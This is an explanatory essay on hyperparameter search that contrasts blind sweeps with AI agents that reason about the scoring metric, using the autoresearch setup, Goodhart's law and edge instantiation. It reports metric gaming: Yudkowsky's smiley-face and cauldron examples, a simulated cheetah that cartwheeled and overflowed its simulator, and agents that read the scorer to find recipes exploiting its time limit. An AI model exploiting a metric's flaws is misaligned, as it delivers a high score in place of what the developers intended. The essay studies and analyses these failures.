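# Intelligent search versus blind sweeps in reaching edge solutions

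## Training runs, recipes and scores

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A developer sets them through a training run, a computation that gradually adjusts the weights until the model does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Before the run starts, the developer chooses a recipe, which specifies how big the model is, which data it trains on, what counts as an error, how fast the weights may change, and when to stop. The first recipe is rarely the best one, so developers train models with many different recipes, score each finished model, and use the scores to decide what to try next.

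A finished model comes out of two searches, one inside the other. In the inner loop, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts a model's weights during a single run. In the outer loop, a person, a program or an AI agent uses the scores to choose which recipe to try next. People disagree about how much the outer loop can do. Some think a searcher who understands what the score rewards can find strange and excellent recipes that a blind search would almost never find. Others think gradient descent determines what a model learns, no matter who picked the recipe.

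### One training run

Take a small language model with about 50 million weights, the kind that Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, trained over and over to compare search methods. The weights start out random. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and computes the objective, a number for how badly the model predicted that text. Calculus then yields the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The program shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

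new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Then it takes the next batch and does the same again, until the stopping rule ends the run.

One could also improve a model by guessing. The blog Cold Takes describes a local search for a tic-tac-toe strategy, which starts with a random strategy, changes a handful of its moves at random until a new version beats the old one, and then repeats from the new version. Gradient descent requires no guessing, because the gradient gives a direction of change for all 50 million weights at once.

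Seen from outside, the whole run is one function:

model = GD(initial weights, data, objective, settings)

The outer loop chooses what goes inside the brackets. How much of it can change depends on the set-up. One public example is *autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), a small package of code in which an AI agent tries to improve a language model overnight.

| Argument | What it contains | Can an outer loop choose it? | In *autoresearch* |
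|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The values at the start of the run | In part: the recipe gives the rule for drawing them, and chance supplies the values | Open |
| Data | The text the model trains on | Yes | Locked |
| Objective | The error that gradient descent lowers | Yes | Open |
| Settings | Architecture, optimizer, hyperparameters, stopping rule | Yes | Open, but every run stops after five minutes |

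The architecture is the layout of the network, the optimizer is the exact rule that turns gradients into steps, and hyperparameters are numbers such as the learning rate. The table omits the finished weights because they are the output of training. An outer loop can discard a model based on its score, but it cannot set a weight directly.

### What a recipe and a score look like

Ferreira and colleagues turned Karpathy's training script into a search problem by collecting every constant in capital letters, which gave 14 hyperparameters. One is the network's depth, which is 8 layers by default and could vary from 4 to 24. Another is the amount of text per step, which is 524,288 tokens (short pieces of text) by default and could vary from 65,536 to about two million. Four are learning rates for different groups of weights. Another selects one of six patterns that determine which layers use all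 the preceding text and which use only the nearby part. Software picked the 14 hyperparameters, but the researchers set the ranges by hand, so even the most mechanical search in this space depends on their judgment about where good recipes lie.

The metric is the number by which the outer loop ranks the finished models. Here it is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, so a "high-scoring" recipe is one that does well on the metric, even when that means a low number. Karpathy's starting recipe reaches about 0.991. He chose this measure because it does not depend on vocabulary size, so it allows fair comparisons between architectures. The text comes from a validation set, which is data that stays out of training but that the outer loop uses repeatedly to compare models. A held-out test is stricter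 because neither training nor the outer loop has used its data.

Most people want low bits per byte only as a proxy for a model that writes or reasons well.

### Standard ways to search

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) points out that trying recipes by hand becomes infeasible once there are many hyperparameters. Researchers have built a family of programs to try them instead.

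Grid search takes a few evenly spaced values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. With three values for each of the 14 hyperparameters above, that comes to almost 4.8 million runs, which would take about 45 years on a single processor at five minutes per run. Random search draws each value from a distribution that the user specifies. *POCAII* (2025), a paper on a newer search method, gives uniform and log-uniform distributions as typical choices. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that random trials are more efficient than trials on a grid. Both methods are blind sweeps because they choose each recipe without using the scores of earlier ones.

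Bayesian optimization does use the scores. In the description that *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition* (2025) gives, it suits functions that are expensive to evaluate and have no known formula. The program fits a cheap statistical stand-in, the surrogate, to the results so far, and a second function weighs unexplored regions against promising ones to pick the next candidate. (Papers in this field sometimes call that pick the "inner" optimization, which has nothing to do with the inner loop of training.) A widely used version is the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* in 2011. As *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) sets out, TPE splits past runs into a better and a worse group and estimates how densely each group covers each part of the search space. It then favours candidates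 for which the ratio

density among better runs / density among worse runs

is large.

Evolution strategies work with a population. The best-known is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains in detail. In each generation the program draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution

x ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the centre, σ the overall step size and C a matrix that describes the cloud's shape. It ranks the candidates by score, moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, and adjusts C and σ so that the next cloud stretches along directions that have paid off.

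TPE and CMA-ES are score-guided searches. They treat the training run as what Hansen calls a black box, where the values at the points already tried are the only information available. Some recipes need more memory than the processor has, and Ferreira and colleagues recorded such a run as a score of 100, far worse than any real result. CMA-ES moves away from such recipes only after enough of them have crashed, whereas an engineer can work out before the first run that a deep network with a huge batch will not fit in memory. Directed search chooses candidates by reasoning about why they will score well. Putting a language model in the outer loop does not guarantee directed search, since two of the language-model methods in the same experiments crashed about as often as random search.

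### An AI agent in the outer loop

Karpathy's package has three files that matter. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, all of which the agent may change freely. The third contains plain-language instructions written by the human. The agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the validation score improved. It then repeats the process, completing about twelve experiments an hour and about a hundred in a night. Fortune (2026) reported that the analyst Janakiram MSV had named the arrangement "the Karpathy Loop" and reduced it to one file that the agent can modify, one objectively testable metric and a fixed time limit per experiment.

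In one variant that Ferreira and colleagues tested, the language model receives the history of trials and can only suggest values for the 14 hyperparameters. In another, it edits the source code freely, as in Karpathy's original, so it can try changes that go beyond hyperparameter values.

The keep-or-discard rule is the same one the tic-tac-toe search uses, and it requires no intelligence. The agent's role is to choose what to try next. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) explicitly treats the language model as the proposal generator inside an otherwise classical search. Any searcher has a proposal distribution, the probabilities with which it would try each candidate next. In random search, the user specifies this distribution in advance, whereas an agent's distribution depends on its background knowledge of training and on what it has read in the code and the log.

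### Edge instantiation

Stronger search brings a difficulty that the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 encyclopedia-style entry on LessWrong. He argues that the maximum of a stated criterion tends to lie at an extreme edge of the solution space, where the person who stated it was not looking. His first example goes back to Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training examples. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. The criterion is the number of smiles, with no limit on their size, so the smallest faces give the highest score. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

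This claim is stronger than saying that instructions are ambiguous. An outcome picked at random from those that satisfy the wording might or might not surprise the designer, but picking the highest-scoring one surprises the designer systematically. Yudkowsky also doubts that patches help much. An agent told to fill a cauldron while moving no more than 50 kilograms of material may build other agents to carry the rest of the water. He offered all this as a hypothesis about very capable systems, and expected the problem to get worse as a system searches a wider space, because a narrow space may contain only normal-looking solutions.

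A training recipe can show the same pattern on a harmless scale. Suppose a developer wants a good general way to train language models and uses Karpathy's metric, the score after five minutes of training on one particular processor. The score does not depend on what would happen in the sixth minute, so the winning recipe could well have a network small enough to process a lot of text in the time allowed, with learning rates that would ruin a longer run. Training time and hardware play the part that the size of the faces played for Hibbard. Karpathy promises only the best model "for your platform in that time budget" and warns that results from different machines are not comparable. The recipe is the right answer for someone who wants a five-minute model, but this developer wanted a method that carries over to month-long runs. For that purpose it is an edge solution, a candidate that scores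 very high while lying far from the cases the metric was designed for.

### Selective and predictive optimization

How a search reaches an extreme may matter as much as whether it does. In the forum post *Optimisation*, Raymond Douglas, a researcher on agency and optimization, distinguishes two ways a thing can become good at achieving an outcome. In predictive optimization, predictions about how to reach the outcome guide the behaviour, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. In selective optimization, something filters for whatever happens to work, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics. Douglas grants that many cases mix the two. He thinks confusing them causes problems, because people who mistake a selected system for a predictive one will expect it to cope with new situations better than it does.

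The outer loop fits this scheme fairly well. A blind sweep followed by picking the top score is selection, and directed search is prediction with a test at the end. The inner loop is harder to place. Douglas lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective, but a commenter objected that selection removes members from a varied population, while gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another commenter replied that gradient descent can be viewed as choosing among all the possible small steps based on the slope of the error, and that, like natural selection, it works locally with little or no foresight.

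The reply has some mathematical support. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and fitter variants tend to survive, the average step points along the gradient. But the procedures differ, since gradient descent computes its direction without building and scoring any neighbours. Another forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses a narrower definition, which it equates with Abram Demski's term "selection": a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. By that standard, the outer loop selects but gradient descent does not. Another commenter on Douglas's post noted that a predictive process can set up a selective one, as when a programmer writes a genetic algorithm. An agent does much the same when it reasons its way to a recipe and then leaves the weights to gradient descent, at least if gradient descent counts as selective.

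### Two theses

The argument for directed search is that it can find rare solutions. In LessWrong's *Optimization*, Yudkowsky describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions predicted to hit otherwise improbable targets, and measures its power by how improbable those targets were (one in a million is 19.9 bits). A searcher that understands why a metric rewards a recipe can infer an extreme version before anyone has tried anything similar, then test it in about one run. A grid or random sweep would almost never draw that recipe. On this view, better understanding in the outer loop lets the search reach regions that earlier practice never visited, including some where the metric diverges from what the developer wants.

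The opposing thesis is that the outer loop only supplies settings to gradient descent, which returns the same model from the same settings whether an expert chose them or they were picked at random. The outer loop gets one number back from each run, while the inner loop gets a correction for every weight at every step. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes a similar imbalance in animals, whose lifetimes together contain many billions of learning steps before reproduction slightly shifts the balance of traits, though its purpose is to argue that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. On this view, what a model learns comes from its data and from gradient descent's inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The recipe mostly changes how fast the model learns and how much compute it needs.

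Training data is where the two theses are hardest to keep apart, because the outer loop chooses it and gradient descent learns from it.

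## What grid and random sweeps can reach

A blind sweep finds an unusual recipe only by happening to draw it. The odds depend on how much of the sweep's proposal distribution falls on such recipes and how many runs the developer can pay for.

### The odds of a hit

Let p be the probability that one random trial lands in the region of interest. The trial misses with probability 1 − p. Because the trials are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

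1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, it takes about 0.69/p trials to have an even chance of at least one success, and about 3/p to have a 95% chance. The table applies the formula to five-minute runs on one processor, as in *autoresearch*.

| Share of draws that land in the region | Chance of a hit in 500 trials | Trials for even odds | Time for those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | Almost certain | 6 | 30 minutes |
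| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 69 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 693 | 2.4 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | About 693,000 | 6.6 years |

Some real problems belong in the top row. On a simple set of handwritten digits, Bergstra and Bengio found that 4 or 8 random trials often did as well as much larger experiments, which suggests that the best recipes fill a quarter or an eighth of that space. A budget of 500 trials is also realistic. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, random search tried about 568 recipes a day, partly because more than half of them ran out of memory and crashed within 30 seconds. A search of 568 trials has about a 50% chance of hitting a region that makes up 1 in 820 draws.

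A one-in-a-million recipe can look ordinary. With 14 hyperparameters, a recipe that needs each one to fall within a particular 37% of its range is about that rare, since 0.37^14 is roughly a millionth. A recipe is about as rare if it needs only four hyperparameters to fall within particular 3% windows of their ranges and the other ten can take any value. Yudkowsky's edge solutions, which have a few unconstrained features at extreme values, look more like this second kind.

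### Why random draws beat a grid

The size of a grid is the product of the number of values for each hyperparameter, so three values for each of 14 hyperparameters require 3^14 = 4,782,969 runs, or 45 years. Two values each would require 16,384 runs, or 57 days, but two values are too few to learn much about the effect of the learning rate. Bergstra and Bengio also studied an older kind of network with up to 32 hyperparameters, where even two values each would require more than four billion runs, and a single run could take hours.

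Grid search wastes most of its trials when only a few hyperparameters matter. With nine trials and two hyperparameters, one important and one irrelevant, a three-by-three grid tests only three values of the important one, each three times. Nine random trials test nine different values of it, so random search is as efficient as it would be without the irrelevant hyperparameter.

The gap widens quickly with more dimensions. Suppose four of the 14 hyperparameters matter. The grid of 4.8 million runs covers only 3^4 = 81 combinations of those four, and repeats each one 59,049 times with different values of the other ten. If a good recipe needs each of the four to fall within an unknown window covering 3% of its range, the grid has about a one in 15,000 chance of including a value inside all four windows. The same number of random trials would have about a 98% chance of hitting the region at least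 once.

In real tuning problems, often only a few of the settings matter. Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model to the scores of small neural networks with seven hyperparameters, and found that between one and four of them mattered. The learning rate always did, but the others varied by data set, so a researcher could not know in advance which ones to build a grid on. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

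A grid can come close to random search if the good region does not line up with the hyperparameter axes. Random points also leave accidental gaps, so sequences that spread points more evenly did a few percentage points better in the same paper's simulations. None of these methods changes p. Random search avoids using up trials on hyperparameters that do not matter, but a tiny window in those that do is as hard to hit as before.

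### How slowly the best score improves

Often the developer has no sharply bounded target and just keeps the best of n scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 500 is 3.0 above it, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Going from 500 runs to 10,000 takes twenty times as many runs and gains less than one standard deviation. The tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that, for large n, the best score grows only roughly in proportion to √(2 ln n). A single draw lands more than five standard deviations above the mean about once in 3.5 million tries.

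Recipe scores also run into a ceiling. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, worked out how random search approaches it. Near the best recipe in a search space, the error rises with the square of the distance in each direction that matters. The recipes below a given error y therefore fill an ellipsoid, and the chance of drawing one of them is

F(y) = ((y − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2)

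Here α is the best error that the space allows, β measures how widely the errors spread above it, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Leaving aside the luck of individual runs, the best of n trials typically sits where F(y) is about 1/n, so the remaining gap is

y − α ≈ (β − α) · n^(−2/γ)

Halving the gap takes 2^(γ/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many when two hyperparameters matter and 32 times as many when ten do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) restates the theory and likewise notes that near-optimal recipes become rarer as more hyperparameters matter.

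Lourie and colleagues tested the theory, with run-to-run noise added, by training 1,024 models in each of three settings, including a language model with 33 million weights. The theory closely fit the best 34% to 57% of the scores. But its curve describes the approach to an optimum that the trials have already begun to find. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in a separate region, 1,024 runs have about a 0.1% chance of reaching it, so a curve that flattens out is weak evidence that nothing better exists elsewhere. Bergstra and Bengio likewise note that their quick successes assume the search has not missed a tiny region of much better recipes.

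### How far selection can move the odds

Developers of language models use the same procedure under the name best-of-n: draw n answers, score them and keep the top one. Researchers measure how far this shifts the odds with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected candidates, of

ln(probability after selection / probability before selection)

The calculation is short. Rank every possible candidate by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be its percentile. Before selection, u is spread evenly. The best of n falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, so the density of the winner's percentile is n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

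ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 500 this comes to 5.22 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Many papers had treated the expression as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most make the better outcome certain, a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The expression is close to exact when each outcome is very unlikely and n is not too large.

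A searcher that always proposed recipes from a one-in-a-million region would differ from the random sweep by at least ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, which equals the 19.9 bits in Yudkowsky's measure. The bound for best-of-n reaches 13.8 nats only at about 2.7 million runs. More simply, a recipe must be among the draws to win, so selection can make it at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw. For n = 500 and p = one in a million, that limit is again 0.05%.

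### Lucky scores and broken metrics

So far this section has treated the score as a measure of quality. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. Two of them require only selection on a score, so they can affect a blind sweep as much as an intelligent search.

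They call one of these regressional. The metric is the goal plus noise:

M = G + noise

Picking the candidate with the highest M favours both high G and lucky noise. If G and the noise vary equally and both follow normal distributions, luck accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the mean. Lourie and colleagues measured this kind of luck by retraining eight recipes for an image classifier 128 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. For reasonably good recipes, the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. With that much noise, the winner of a sweep of 500 equally good recipes would look about 0.36 points better than average.

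The other is extremal, where selection pushes candidates into a region in which the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the goal equals M + x up to some threshold and M + y beyond it. Their example is an instrument that measures wind speed correctly until the wind exceeds its design tolerance, and then reads too low. The relationship may also have been an approximation all along, such as a straight line that fits every ordinary case because the curvature shows only at the extremes.

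Retraining the winner with new seeds would expose most of the lucky noise but not an extremal failure. A recipe that works well for five minutes and fails in the sixth would get the same high score again. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two problems to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. It also observes that typical outputs avoid this kind of failure. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer running a small blind sweep, since most of its candidates are typical, but the risk also depends on the size of the rare errors.

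### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's true value V and an error X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens to V among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. The result depends on the tail of X. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a huge sum, it is most likely because one of them is huge, rather than because both are fairly large.

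They proved two contrasting results for the case in which X and V are independent:

- If X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the survivors approaches the average of all candidates. In the limit, selecting on the score gains nothing.
- If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, as normal noise does, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the survivors grows without bound.

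(The heavy-tail result needs a slightly stronger condition than the definition above, which the common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy.)

A toy example shows how this affects a sweep. Each run's true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a bug that adds a bonus of anywhere from a hundred to many millions of points. Any run with the bug beats every run without it, and the largest bonus wins regardless of quality. The winner's expected quality is about 1.5 with 10 runs and 2.3 with 100, but it falls to 1.8 with 500 and close to 0 with 5,000, because by then the bug has almost certainly appeared. Beyond some point, more blind search makes the result worse, even if nobody understands the bug.

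Here the end result is no better than picking a recipe at random, and it can be worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and metric determines which form applies.

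The evidence on real tails is thin and comes from a different kind of metric. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that score text for use in training chatbots. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Even light tails are not enough, because the reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real metrics violate this. In their counterexample, mediocre candidates get large normal errors, and very good and very bad candidates get none. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail, yet the highest scores all go to mediocre candidates. Recipes could easily behave like this if, say, only certain unremarkable architectures triggered a flaw in the scoring code.

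### When a blind sweep does find an extreme

The pessimism about blind search applies only when p is small. A flaw in a metric may occupy a large part of the space, and then ordinary tuning will run into it.

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) found such a case in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned a learning system that builds a model of a simulated world and uses it to plan actions. In one task, the system controls a two-legged "cheetah" and earns reward for speed. They tried three methods: (1) random search with 40 recipes, (2) a method that starts many random recipes and gives longer runs to the better ones, and (3) population-based training, which copies the best runs over the worst during training and then perturbs their settings. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead of running, and a few went so fast that the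 simulator failed with a numerical overflow. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain for a general audience, in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, that the agents had found they could turn a stumble into a cartwheel and chain cartwheels to build up speed.

The final rewards were about ten times what an expert's settings had achieved. Neither the hyperparameters nor the search methods specified a cartwheel. The recipe only had to make the agent learn well enough, and the agent found the cartwheel through its own learning and planning. Bizarre behaviour therefore does not require a bizarre recipe, which favours the view that it comes mostly from the inner loop.

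Population-based training, which uses scores, reached the highest rewards during the search, so the case does not isolate blind search. But when the team reran the best settings on the cheetah, those from random search and from the method that gave better recipes longer runs beat those from population-based training. Close attention to scores could even hinder learning. In one part of the experiments, a variant that returned to an earlier state whenever performance dropped produced fast runners but no cartwheels, because it replaced agents that stumbled, as they must before they can learn to roll.

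A good choice of scale can also raise p. One of the learning rates in Ferreira and colleagues' search ranges from 0.005 to 0.2. If a flaw appears only below 0.01, uniform draws land there 2.6% of the time, and log-uniform draws land there 19% of the time. Lourie and colleagues recommend starting with a logarithmic scale for hyperparameters that must be positive. A developer who follows that advice would hit this flaw about seven times as often, even without looking for it.

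### Recipes outside the search space

A sweep cannot draw a recipe outside its search space, no matter how long it runs. For such a recipe, p is exactly zero, so 1 − (1 − p)^n is zero for every n.

The search space used by Ferreira and colleagues excludes many possible configurations. Its minimum is four layers, so a sweep can't try a three-layer network, even if one would score best under a five-minute limit. Weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, stops at 0.5. The attention setting offers only six of the 16 possible patterns of short and long reach across four layers. The space also excludes changes that no constant in the script expresses, such as a new optimizer or a different objective. Score-guided methods have the same limits when they search the same space. The agent that edits source code does not, although it must still follow the rules of the task.

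Developers can widen the space to find better models, but the search then takes more trials. When Bergstra and Bengio added choices about how to preprocess the data, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the old grids consistently, because many of the new choices were harmful. With 64 trials or more, it found better models than the narrower search had. Wider ranges can also lower p very quickly. If the good region stays the same size, making the range ten times as wide for each of three hyperparameters makes a hit a thousand times less likely per trial. And a sweep can only vary what someone has already defined as a variable, so a person or an agent has to think of a new kind of recipe before random search can try it.

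## How a searcher that understands the metric chooses candidates

A directed searcher designs each recipe with a reason to expect a high score, then trains the model to test that reason.

### The steps of directed search

In the five-minute task in *autoresearch*, for example, the agent first reads the task and whatever it can see of the scorer. It can read in the locked scoring file that training stops after five minutes, however much text the model has processed by then.

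Next the agent forms hypotheses about what would improve the score. One might be that a smaller network would score better because it could process more text, even though it would have fewer layers. To test this, the agent might build a candidate that cuts the network from eight layers to six and changes nothing else.

After the run, the agent reads the log as well as the score. If the score got worse and the model processed hardly any more text than before, something other than depth was limiting its speed, and the run didn't properly test the hypothesis. If the score got worse even though the model processed a third more text, the extra text did not make up for losing two layers, and the agent should drop the idea or try seven layers. The score could be the same in both cases, so a searcher that sees only scores cannot tell them apart.

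Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, ran this procedure on three public training recipes, using agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7. In the largest search, the agent started a session with the leading scores, a summary of earlier hypotheses and the ten latest trials. It edited the training code, checked that the code was valid and small enough, and submitted it with a one-sentence hypothesis and a predicted change in the score. An evaluator outside the agent's control trained the model and returned the score, the timings and, after a crash, the line where the program failed.

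In one chain of trials, the logs led to an idea that the first trial's score would not have suggested. The recipe trained a 12-layer language model within a fixed time limit. One agent traced a slowdown to the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones, and moved all 12 to a faster routine. A later agent read in the logs that training now had time to spare and used it to train on more text, which produced the largest single gain of that search.

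Ning and colleagues also tested how much the record of past trials matters. On another recipe, the agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials when they could read the record, and 3 when they could not. Without it, the agents still had their general knowledge and the current best score, but they could not see that the best recipe was already close to the evaluation time limit. They exceeded that limit in 61.5% of their trials, against 19.0% for the agents with the record. There was only one run of each kind, though the gap is wide.

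*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) reports a similar effect for an agent that rewrites another agent's program. Removing the traces of what each function had done, and the editing guidance built on them, cut final success from 36% to 18%. The comparison used only one run per version and 50 test tasks. The version without traces also had no limit on edit size, so the missing traces may explain only part of the drop.

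### What each kind of searcher uses

Searchers differ in how much they know before they pick a recipe. Each row of the table adds something to the row above it.

| Searcher | What it uses | How it might set the network's depth in the five-minute task | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sweep | Only the ranges the user set | Draws a number from 4 to 24 | Anything earlier runs could have taught it |
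| Score-guided search | Past scores | Moves towards depths that have scored well | A good region whose surroundings score no better than average |
| Searcher with general knowledge | Also what people know about training | Starts from depths that usually suit this much computing power | Peculiarities of this scorer |
| Searcher with a model of the scorer | Also how the scorer turns a finished model into a number | Works out what five minutes on this processor favours, however odd the answer | Whatever its model of the scorer leaves out |

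Score-guided search needs gradually improving scores to follow. If a small region of excellent recipes is surrounded by recipes that all score about the same, TPE and CMA-ES have no more information about where it is than random search does until one of their candidates lands inside. A searcher with a model of the scorer can use that model to pick candidates in the region directly.

General knowledge gives a searcher a good first guess but helps little after that. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) had a language model write control programs for mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone gained little after the first proposals, while the versions that used scores to select and mutate earlier programs kept improving.

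For edge solutions, the difference between the last two rows matters most. General knowledge of training comes from recipes that people have already used, so it leads a searcher towards ordinary ones. Ning and colleagues note that their agents combined and repaired known techniques but invented nothing as new as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A model of the scorer is knowledge about the score itself, so it can lead a searcher to recipes that nobody has had a reason to try.

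### From p to q

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) describes all these searches as a series of draws from a proposal distribution, which the searcher may update after each result. A blind sweep never updates its distribution. Knowledge helps a search only by changing how likely each candidate is to be drawn.

Let p again be the sweep's chance of landing in the region of interest on one draw, and q the directed searcher's chance. If both stay constant from trial to trial, the expected number of trials up to the first hit is 1/p for the sweep and 1/q for the directed searcher. The advantage, in bits, is

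log₂(q / p)

Active information is the ratio of a search's success probability to that of a baseline search, expressed in bits. Each bit halves the expected number of trials. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) describes active information as a measure of the problem-specific knowledge in a search. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (2020) also converts the ratio into bits, with uniform random sampling as the baseline. In Montañez's geometric interpretation, a search with a b-bit advantage does as well as random sampling from a space 2^b times smaller.

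Suppose a sweep hits the region once in a million draws. An agent studies the task and writes down 20 hypotheses about what would produce a very high score. One is right, but the agent can't tell which without testing them, and each test takes one run. It needs at most 20 runs to find the right one, and 10.5 on average. At five minutes a run, testing all 20 takes 100 minutes. The sweep needs a million runs on average, or nine and a half years, and its chance of a hit within 20 runs is 0.002%. On the agent's first run, q is 1/20, so its advantage is log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits.

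Leaving aside lucky hits, q is a product:

q = P(the hypothesis is right) × P(the agent builds on it) × P(the candidate lands in the region)

The next table varies the factors one at a time. Candidates can be picked from the list more than once here, so the first row shows 20 expected runs instead of 10.5.

| Case | q | Expected runs | Advantage over the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right hypothesis in 20, and every test of it succeeds | 1/20 | 20 | 15.6 bits |
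| Only one test in four of the right hypothesis lands in the region | 1/80 | 80 | 13.6 bits |
| The agent acts on the right hypothesis only one time in 100 | 1/2,000 | 2,000 | 9.0 bits |

The whole difficulty now is writing a list that contains a right entry. Montañez proves that, for a fixed problem, at most a fraction p/q of all possible proposal distributions reach a success rate of q. Here that bound is one in 50,000, so an agent is unlikely to have such a distribution by accident. The related no-free-lunch theorems show that no search beats blind sampling on average over all possible problems. The case for directed search therefore depends on real scorers being a special kind of problem, because people write them for a stated purpose, often in code that an agent can read.

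Developers seldom measure how much an intelligent search gains over a random one. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that rewrite their own configurations or code for recommendation and ranking. None had been compared with a random search given an equal budget. For very rare regions, measuring the gain directly would be impractical anyway, because estimating a probability of one in a million takes millions of runs.

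### What the argument needs

The example assumes a lot in the agent's favor, starting with a space of candidates open enough to contain the region. Otherwise q is zero, as is p for a sweep. A small space also limits the agent's advantage, which is at most log₂(1/p) because q cannot exceed 1. When one recipe in eight is good, the limit is 3 bits, so a perfect searcher needs one run and a sweep needs eight.

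The scorer's weakness must also be something an agent can describe or infer. A time limit qualifies, because its consequences follow from reading the rules. A high score that depends on an accidental interaction among ten settings may have no description short of the recipe itself, and then the agent has to sample like everyone else. Montañez puts a ceiling on the average success rate:

q ≤ (I + D + 1) / log₂(1/p)

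Here I is the information that the searcher's sources carry about where the target lies, and D measures how predictable the target was beforehand. For a one-in-a-million target the denominator is 19.9, so a searcher that succeeds in half its runs needs I and D to add up to about 9 bits. Hiding the scoring code reduces I, but an agent that knows how people usually write scorers and what they forget to check still benefits from D.

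The agent's model of the scorer also has to be roughly correct. Suppose the region contains only shallow networks, which make up half of the sweep's draws. An agent convinced that depth always helps might make only 1% of its proposals shallow. If it otherwise draws at random, its q is a fiftieth of p, so it needs 50 million runs on average where the sweep needs one million. That is an advantage of −5.6 bits. In Montañez's geometric reading, the mistake is equivalent to making the space 50 times larger.

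Language models may carry such biases without anyone noticing. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) warns that a language model that repeatedly rewrites a program may steer it towards standard structures from the model's training data. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a study of rules for discarding parts of a language model's working memory, the model refined its starting programs but did not discover distant families of programs. This result is only suggestive, because the study's long search was run once. A searcher can also persist with bad hypotheses. In experiments by Ning and colleagues, a lone agent spent 35 of 200 trials on one cluster of similar ideas, and 32 of those trials crashed before training began.

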